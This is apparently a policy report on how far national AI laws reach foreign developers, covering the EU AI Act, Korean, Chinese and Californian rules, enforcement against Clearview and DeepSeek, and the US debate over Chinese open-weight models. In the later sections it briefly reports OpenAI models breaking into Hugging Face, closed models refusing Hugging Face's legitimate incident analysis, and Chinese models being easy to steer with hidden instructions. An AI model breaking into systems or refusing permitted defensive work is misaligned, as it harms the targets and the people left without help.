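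South Korea's AI law requires a foreign company with no office in the country to appoint a domestic representative if it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, earned at least 10 billion won from AI services, or had a million daily users in the country. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would matter little to a company the size of OpenAI, so its reasons to comply would be its reputation and its relations with the Korean government.

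China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Hogue-Spears explains in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the measures don't cover research and internal tools. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the public. By April 2025, 346 generative AI services had filed. The rules also impose political limits on content, which Hogue-Spears thinks American companies would refuse to accept. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

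The Chinese measures apply to services offered in China, whatever the developer's nationality. A Hangzhou company that offered a model only to users abroad would be outside them, as would an American laboratory that did the same. China could use other powers to restrict the Hangzhou company. In the summer of 2026, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

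California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 therefore covers some of the unreleased models that the EU Act misses.

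SB 53 has no territorial clause. California's courts presume that the state's statutes apply only within California unless the legislature intended otherwise, and the US Constitution limits how far a state may regulate business elsewhere. A foreign developer that offers its model to Californians is probably covered, but one that does not could argue that the law does not apply to it. Few foreign developers come near the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues estimate that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are both below it.

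| Law | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Local contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market, paid or free | Providers in any country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Authorised representative for foreign providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Conduct anywhere that affects the Korean market or users in Korea | Developers of AI and companies that offer products or services based on it | 30 million won | Domestic representative for large foreign companies |
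| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Service providers, including those abroad | Penalties under other Chinese laws, or suspension of the service; blocking if it comes from abroad | None named in the measures |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; no territorial clause | Developers of such models, with extra duties for large ones | $1 million per violation, for large developers | None |

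### Will developers follow EU rules everywhere?

A law can also influence people it does not bind. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through adoption by firms or other governments. A firm may apply EU rules to all its customers because it is cheaper to run one product than two. A government may copy the rules into its own law, which then binds even local firms that do no business in Europe. The evidence for these two processes differs.

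The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the usual example of voluntary adoption. Companies rebuilt how they collected, stored and processed personal data to comply with it, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system running for people outside the EU.

Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that AI is different because a company can split compliance by market. A developer can offer the same trained model in every country, with full risk assessments for its European customers and only the minimum disclosure elsewhere. Building the model is the expensive part, so a second set of documents adds little cost. Christoph makes one exception for frontier models, where rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

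Schwab and colleagues contrast Christoph's argument with an earlier one by Iradukunda about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Iradukunda reasons that all the code's safety measures apply to the model, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the code would become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

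Both arguments hold for some of the Act's duties. A developer cannot protect its weights from theft only in Europe, since a thief who copies them from a server in Texas gets the same model. Tests for dangerous abilities also cover the whole model, and if developers respond by training it to refuse certain requests, that training affects users everywhere. But a report to the AI Office gives regulators in Brazil no information, and filters that run alongside a model, like the classifiers Anthropic added to Fable 5, could in principle be stricter in one region than another.

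There is little evidence of how companies have responded in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing committed the two companies to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks become unacceptable, which would be difficult to do for European users alone. But both had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, two years before the code was ready, so the code may largely describe what they were already doing. OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident also suggests that companies that sign don't automatically make every European duty part of their routine.

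Better evidence would be a safety measure that developers adopted because of the Act, had not already planned, and also applied outside Europe. Without such an example, the case for a Brussels effect on frontier developers rests mostly on the cost of treating Europe differently.

European companies can also pass the rules on by contract. Okoro and Radeljić describe how an African technology firm may have to answer questionnaires, accept audits and promise to report incidents because a European customer needs the information for its own compliance. The firm takes on these duties even if the Act does not apply to it. This works well with suppliers that need a particular customer, but a frontier developer has far more bargaining power, and its customers usually have to accept its terms.

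### Have other governments copied the Act?

Other governments have adopted the EU's terms more readily than its obligations. Schwab and colleagues trace the regulatory concept of general-purpose AI to the EU AI Act. Of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

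Those figures describe the law in July 2026, when several countries were still drafting laws. The researchers consider some of Kenya's and Nigeria's draft duties for providers among the most demanding in their sample. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

Similarities between laws do not prove copying either. South Korea's requirement for a domestic representative resembles the EU's requirement for an authorised representative, but South Korea had already imposed a similar duty on foreign internet companies in 2019. China's measures came into force a year before the EU Act. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU Act, according to Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues.

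The analyst Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that technology laws could once spread abroad because few politicians paid attention to them, but that those conditions no longer hold. Leicht also considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, and thinks that countries without such developers should focus on how people use AI within their borders. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules fits this view. The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be a more direct test, because the Commission would be acting against American companies under the part of the Act that lawmakers did not postpone.

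### Developers A to D under the EU Act

The four imaginary developers look different if their ties are to the EU instead of the United States.

A is now a European company, but whether the model rules apply depends on where it offers its models. If it trained a model in Paris and offered it only in Brazil, it would not be placing that model on the EU market. In practice A will almost certainly sell in the EU, and the Commission can then enforce the rules against a company whose offices and bank accounts are there.

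B, the foreign company with European customers, is the developer lawmakers had in mind. It needs a representative, must answer the AI Office's questions and risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover. Owning European assets, such as an office building in Dublin, would not bring B under the rules for AI models unless it also offered a model in the EU.

C does no business in the EU but relies on European technology or computing power. It might train its model in a Finnish data centre and sell it only in Japan. The Act's model rules would not apply, since they attach no conditions to the supply of computing power. Dutch export controls on chipmaking machines from ASML, the leading maker, could affect C's chip suppliers, but they do not address the safety of C's model.

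D has no customers, assets or suppliers in the EU and publishes open weights. US orders barely affected D, but the EU Act may bind it. If D releases its model as part of a commercial activity and anyone in the EU can download it, D has probably placed it on the EU market. If the model also took more than 10^25 operations to train, D must normally appoint a representative and assess the model's systemic risks, even though D charges nothing for the model.

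D could try to avoid this by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider and takes over the duties. That company may be much easier for the Commission to reach than D, but it may know little about how D trained the model.

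## Can a country keep out foreign models that break its rules?

The EU AI Act may apply to developer D, which has no ties to Europe, but D could ignore it. European regulators have already dealt with two AI companies that told them European law did not apply: DeepSeek and Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview collects pictures of faces from public websites and social media, and its customers, mainly police forces, search them for matches. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million for using people's faces without a legal basis. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total almost €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company called the Dutch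 fine unenforceable and said it had no office or customers in the EU.

It may well be right about enforcement. US courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so a European regulator has to find money or property in its own territory to collect from. The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and in 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Either step would matter mostly if a director travelled to Europe.

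In Britain, Clearview has spent years disputing the regulator's jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview had no British office and offered no services to British customers, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* notes. But the regulator relied on British data protection law's coverage of foreign companies whose use of personal data relates to monitoring how people in the UK behave.

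A first tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal thought the company was within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope (the kinds of activity it covers), because its customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered exempt. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this and confirmed the regulator's jurisdiction. It sent the case back without deciding whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case in October 2026, more than four years after the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued that it does not monitor anyone's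 behaviour and that having to delete data could end its business.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This was a weak argument, because EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU, and DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian app stores. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January. The next day the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

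The order applied to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, and an Italian company could still download them and run the model on its own servers. That would solve the privacy problem, because DeepSeek would then receive no data from Italy. But if the authority had been worried about a dangerous capability of the model itself, the order would not have helped.

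South Korea had more success. It suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, and the company admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean law. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. It was evidently willing to change how it handled data to keep its Korean users, but changing how it trained its models would have been much more expensive.

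### What a government can do at home

If a foreign developer refuses to comply, a government can still seize property the developer has in the country. It can also pressure the people there who distribute, host, buy or use the developer's products.

Fines are slow to collect even when the company has offices in the country that imposes them. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, whose data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines. Companies have paid barely €20 million of that, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay it. If Ireland wins in court, it will probably collect much of the money because these companies have a lot to lose there, whereas Clearview has nothing in Europe to seize.

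App stores are a better target because there are so few of them. A 2024 US law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they distributed or hosted TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it. In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up majority control of the American business. The law achieved this through penalties on American companies, but ByteDance stood to lose about 170 million American users if it refused.

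A government can also tell internet providers to block a website. Users can get around that with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that limits on payments and app downloads still work against hosted services.

Procurement bans are the easiest measure, since a government needs no one else's agreement to choose its software. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. But officials can enforce a ban only if they know which model a product contains. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

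Finally, a state can punish its own users. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. Such a fine is much easier to collect than one on Clearview itself, and it helps explain why the company says it has no EU customers. But Europeans' faces are still in its database.

### Why open weights are harder to block

All these measures work less well on open-weight models, which can run without any connection to their developer. According to Tom's Hardware, copies spread across public repositories and file-sharing networks, and a company can run one in a data centre with no internet connection, where regulators cannot easily see which model it is using.

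A foreign model is even harder to recognise once it has been changed. Companies fine-tune models, compress them, or train other models on their output, until it is unclear whether the result is foreign or domestic. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Thomson Reuters told reporters at its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. A ban on Chinese models would have to define how much retraining it takes for a model to stop counting as Chinese.

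The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, compares keeping out foreign models with removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American phone networks, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast, but a model can pass from one product to another under a new name, and the committees expect it to be harder to trace and replace.

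But the largest models are not that easy to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even compressed to four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Storing them fills the memory of ten H200 chips, and running the model takes more. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore pay a company to host it, so a ban on hosting would affect small American users much more than a bank with its own servers or a criminal abroad.

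### The US debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked it third in the world and another ranked it second. K3 was also far cheaper than comparable American models, and low prices were already the main attraction of Chinese models. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens (pieces of text) for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half by using models such as Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

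Within a week the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, but said it supported open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for theft of this kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

Moonshot denied it. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about eighteen days when K3 came out. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had mattered much, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Three US security agencies nevertheless concluded in September that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data. Moonshot could have used such data in the last stages of training, but it seems unlikely to explain most of K3's abilities.

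The accusation of copying has little to do with safety, because it would not apply to a developer that had not copied anyone's model but released a dangerous one without safeguards.

#### Four measures and what became of them

In 2025, officials considered four ways of restricting Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four, but K3 revived the discussion.

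The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. A listing restricts what others may supply to a company, so listing Moonshot would bind its suppliers of chips and other controlled goods. It would not restrict what Americans may take from the company, although Axios reports that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models. Coinbase uses GLM-5.2 even though its Chinese developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has been on the list since January 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials approved listing those firms in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed no Chinese developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

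The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. It would have bound the hosts, and many would probably have dropped the models, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model with trillions of parameters will behave. The order would also have needed a basis in statute.

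The third option was a rule under the Commerce Department's powers over the supply chain for information technology. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that such a rule could forbid American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. The department used these powers in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in 2025 to ban certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. A model would be harder to remove than Kaspersky's product was, because downloaded weights keep working while antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. The department's powers also rest on IEEPA, so a company could invoke the exception for informational materials. The department drafted rules on Chinese open models in the summer of 2025 but has not adopted them.

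The fourth measure was a public warning from the NSA and the White House cyber office, which would have bound nobody but might have deterred companies from using the models. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) did issue a warning on 8 September 2026, but their main advice was for American laboratories. They named six Chinese developers and recommended that the laboratories detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. This advice may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but it does not include asking companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, to stop using existing ones.

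According to AsiaOne, officials had not restricted the Chinese developers over the matter by 20 November. The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder idea, requiring American companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. That requirement would bind companies like Airbnb. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

Congress is considering measures of its own, but none is law yet. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' joint report, published on 20 November, makes twelve recommendations. These include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would record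 which models a product contains, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

### Restrict them, test them or leave them alone?

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a more gradual path to restriction than the politicians do. It argues that Chinese models are easier to trick with instructions hidden in a document, and that they repeat the Chinese government's account of history even when run on American servers. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Limiting the models to unimportant uses would not solve this, because code written for a start-up may later end up in a defence contractor's product. But a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary, so the government should first test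 the models, then write standards, and only then restrict models that fail.

The standards would apply to American models too, but the article predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. A developer can try to reduce a model's vulnerability to hidden instructions. A failure for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which the article also proposes to measure, would be harder to fix because Chinese law requires political limits on models offered to the public in China. Moonshot could train a separate version for export, but it might decide that the American market was not worth the effort.

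Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a narrower test. Before entering the US market, every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, open or closed, would have to pass checks for hacking ability, help with biological weapons and escape from human control. China already requires foreign models to pass an assessment before they can serve its public, so Beijing would have little basis for objecting to the principle. Anthropic also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, but it wants action against Chinese distillation too.

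Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government can test the model without the developer's cooperation. But by then anyone can download it, so a failed test could keep the model off commercial hosting services and out of products, but not off private servers. A pass would also apply only to the version tested, and a customer could then fine-tune the safeguards away. Testing the model before anyone can download it would require the developer's help.

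The article also says companies that suspect theft should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. This probably would not work for downloaded weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent electronically.

David Sacks opposes restrictions and has long distrusted safety licensing too. After K3's launch, Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An Axios source gave this some support, saying that those laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months. But OpenAI later joined Google, Amazon and 179 other companies in a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open models.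 The motives of those who want a rule are also weak evidence of whether the models are dangerous.

Uren makes a more practical case against a ban. Chinese models are cheap, companies can run them on their own hardware, and they are good at security work that American models refuse. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A ban would remove that option, though an American open model of similar quality would make up for much of the loss. Uren opposes a ban even though he expects people to strip the safeguards from ever more capable open models and misuse them.

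### Protecting users and changing the developer

The debate mixes two aims. One is to protect people and companies at home from models that might leak data, write insecure code or spread propaganda. The other is to make foreign developers build and release their models more safely.

Hosting bans, procurement rules and disclosure serve the first aim, and can achieve a good deal even if the developer ignores them. But they protect people only from models that those people or their suppliers use. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House committees. A rule about which models Korean banks may use would not have stopped that attacker.

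To change what the developer does, a government must offer or withhold something the developer wants, on a condition the developer can meet. For open models, that condition would have to cover steps taken before release, such as testing the model and withholding its weights if it fails. The American proposals mostly don't depend on whether a developer takes these steps. Sanctions for distillation would punish copying, and tighter chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers down, however careful they are.

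Different measures affect different developers, depending on their ties to the country. The table uses the same imaginary developers as before, and the United States is the country that wants to keep a model out.

| Measure | B: has US customers or assets | C: relies on US chips or cloud services | D: publishes open weights, has no US ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The government can collect it from B's US assets | Nothing to seize | Nothing to seize |
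| App-store removal or blocking | B loses US users | No US users to lose | Little effect, since copies of the weights are elsewhere |
| Procurement ban | B loses government customers | No effect | Agencies stop using the model, but D loses no sales |
| Penalties for hosts or users | B loses US income | No effect | Fewer Americans use the model, but D loses no income |
| Entity List | B loses any controlled US supplies | C may lose its chips | Almost no effect |

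A real company can fit more than one column. Moonshot gives its weights away, like D. White House officials say it trained K3 partly on advanced chips in Thailand, which would make it dependent on chip supply, like C. K3's licence also requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially. If large American cloud companies sign and pay, Moonshot will become more like B, with some income that the US government could threaten to cut off. Washington may therefore have more influence over Moonshot's next model than it had over K3.

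## Do stricter rules push AI development abroad?

A government that can regulate its own developers but cannot keep foreign models out may worry that strict rules will only push development abroad. When Biden signed Order 14110 in 2023, lawyers writing on JD Supra warned that some companies might move activities offshore to avoid US rules. This would be regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving or structuring an activity so that a more lenient country's rules apply.

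Critics of AI rules often run together four responses that have quite different effects.

| Response | Example | Rules the developer avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | A US developer reincorporates in Singapore | Rules based on nationality, such as most of the reporting duty proposed under Order 14110 |
| Moving training or hosting | The developer stays American but trains its model in Malaysia | Rules based on where the work happens |
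| Withholding the product | The developer does not launch its model in the EU | Market-access rules, in that market only |
| Losing ground to rivals | Customers switch to a Chinese model | None; the developer still complies but has fewer users |

Moving a company or its training runs abroad to avoid stricter rules is regulatory arbitrage. Withholding a product from a market doesn't change where it is developed. Neither does losing customers to competitors the rules don't cover, but more of the world's AI use then depends on those competitors.

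### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

A strict rule makes developers spend money on tests, paperwork and staff. It may also delay a launch while competitors sell newer models, and it can expose the developer to fines and lawsuits. These burdens are hardest on small companies. Some companies comply by dropping a feature, which is usually much cheaper than moving to another country. In a survey described in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes.

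The largest developers have more to lose by leaving the United States. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. A developer that needs capital and chips on that scale has few other countries to move to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that advanced model development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a small number of countries.

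A developer that left the US would also have to persuade its researchers to move, and it might need US export licences for its chips. Its model weights could be easier to steal in a country with weaker security, and the new host government might make its own demands.

Moving abroad might not free the company from the rule. If developer A, the imaginary US company, moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its American customers, it would be in the same position as developer B, and a US market-access rule would still apply to it.

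Companies also build data centres abroad for reasons unrelated to safety rules. Chan reports that American AI companies increasingly warn of a shortage of electricity for data centres at home. An American company's decision to build a data centre abroad is therefore weak evidence that it wants to avoid regulation.

### When would a rule make things worse?

Some invented numbers help to show when a rule would backfire. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI development, and each causes 1 unit of harm. A new safety rule cuts this to 0.6 for every unit that stays. But x units move to a country where each causes harm of 1.5. Total harm is then

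0.6 × (100 − x) + 1.5 × x = 60 + 0.9x.

Total harm was 100 before the rule, so the rule increases it only if more than about 44 units move abroad. Total harm is 69 if 10 units move and 105 if 50 move.

Whether the rule increases total harm depends heavily on how dangerous development is in the new country. If each unit there causes harm of 1, the same as at home before the rule, the total is 60 + 0.4x, where x is the number of developers who leave. Even if they all leave, the total is no higher than before the rule. If each unit abroad causes harm of 3, the total exceeds its original level once about 17 developers leave. So a rule that drives developers away increases total harm only if they become more dangerous abroad than they were at home without the rule.

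A more effective rule can also reduce total harm even if more developers leave. If it cut the harm at home to 0.2, about 62 units would have to leave before total harm rose. But such a rule would probably cost more to follow, so more developers might go.

The example leaves out development that stops altogether, which reduces the harm but also loses whatever good the models would have done. It fixes the total at 100 units, although foreign rivals may expand even if nobody moves. It also treats all units alike. If most of the danger comes from one or two frontier models, the harm depends mainly on whether their developers leave, and the departure of forty small companies may make little difference. Finally, the example adds up harm worldwide, regardless of who suffers it. A government might accept some pollution in another country if its own citizens were safe, but a model trained abroad can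 help someone attack a hospital at home.

### A rule that moved lead poisoning to Mexico

Economists have studied this problem for decades in polluting industries. They call a country that attracts dirty production through weak rules a pollution haven.

One of the clearest cases is car battery recycling, which releases lead. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) studied the effects in both countries in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

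Airborne lead fell by 44% near American plants where the new limit required a reduction, compared with places that already met the limit. Exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican battery-recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while it fell by about 2% in comparable industries.

To measure the effect on health, the researchers compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. The share with low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5% before the change. In public hospitals that mainly serve poorer women, it rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%. These figures do not show whether total harm increased, because Americans living near the US plants were breathing much less lead.

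Tanaka and his colleagues present the case as a counterexample to the few earlier studies with strong designs, which they say found little sign that rules in rich countries had moved dirty production to poor ones. Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the wider literature and found that environmental rules can have statistically significant short-run effects on trade and plant location, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. The OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, which covers a decade of the OECD's own research, also finds relatively small effects on investment and trade.

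Battery recycling was unusually easy to move because Mexico already had recycling plants, was next door, and had a bilateral agreement that allowed the trade. An AI developer would have more trouble finding a place with enough chips, power and engineers. But once it has trained a model, it can copy the weights to another country in hours. Rules about where a model runs are therefore probably easier to escape than rules about where a company trains it.

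### What the GDPR did to investment

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it regulates companies that deal mostly in software. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that after the law took effect in May 2018, European technology start-ups received fewer investments and less money than start-ups in the United States and the rest of the world. The effect was particularly strong for newer companies and those that relied on data.

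In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) examined which investors pulled back after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. They used deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. This helps separate the law's effect from a general decline in European investment or in data companies. In data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with US investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

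An earlier version of the paper, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), used a simpler comparison between Europe and the United States. Deals led by US investors fell by about 21%, while the 13% fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant. More US investors joined deals led by European investors, presumably because a local partner could judge the legal risks better.

These effects are substantial, but they concern where investors put their money. The earlier version suggests that promising European start-ups may eventually relocate to find funding, but it does not show that any did. The GDPR would still have applied to start-ups that moved to California if they kept their European users. The evidence fits European firms losing ground to foreign rivals better than it fits firms moving abroad to escape the rules.

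### AI products that reached Europe late or not at all

Withholding a product is the best-documented response to stricter rules in AI. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US release, 11% of these models were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld models most often, including about 26% of its releases in the EU.

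GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays mainly to regulation, based on public sources. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where it affected training on personal data. Products that handled images, sound or video had more trouble than those that handled only text. Britain has similar data protection law but fewer delays, so GovAI thinks the difference comes from the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance.

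GovAI found only one delay that affected European access to the best model of the time. The Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. Delays have become rarer, with none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that US national security measures may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation, because of episodes such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June.

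The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. That is only mildly reassuring, because the data end before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

A larger case has since arisen under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the biggest technology platforms. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. EU officials blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) reported that European iPhone owners were still waiting in October.

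Companies have an interest in blaming regulators. CEPA reported during an earlier round of delays that many European policymakers believed American companies were slowing launches to make a political point. Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC defended the delays, arguing that people miss nothing if a product breaks the law, because it is "simply not safe" to release yet, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

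Whoever is right about a particular launch, Apple did not move its engineers, and the developers in GovAI's study did not move their laboratories. Europeans went without some useful products for a time. If a withheld model is dangerous, the rule may protect Europeans from some of its risks, but not from misuse by people in countries where the model is available.

### Has any AI developer moved?

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape an AI safety rule. The warning on JD Supra was a prediction, and Trump revoked Order 14110 before anyone could test it properly. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under California's SB 53, but that law mostly requires documents and reports, and a developer that left would probably still be covered if it kept its Californian customers. Their staying is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a government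 banned a training run.

There is better evidence that developers will move training when a rule blocks something they need. Chinese laboratories have used American chips in foreign data centres because they could not import them. White House officials say Moonshot did this in Thailand. This is regulatory arbitrage, and it worked because moving the computation was easier than doing without the chips.

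Those laboratories avoided an export control, not a safety rule. Still, a government that banned large training runs at home could expect some developers to look for computing power abroad in the same way. The ban would also have to cover its companies' training abroad, as the 2024 reporting proposal did for American companies' foreign branches.

Export controls are also the best example of a US rule that strengthened foreign competitors. Chan says they slowed Chinese AI in the short term but pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips accounted for nearly 41% of it. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society worked in China's technology industry for years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he recalls that the day after the controls took effect, Chinese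 officials called his friends in the chip business to ask whether they needed money.

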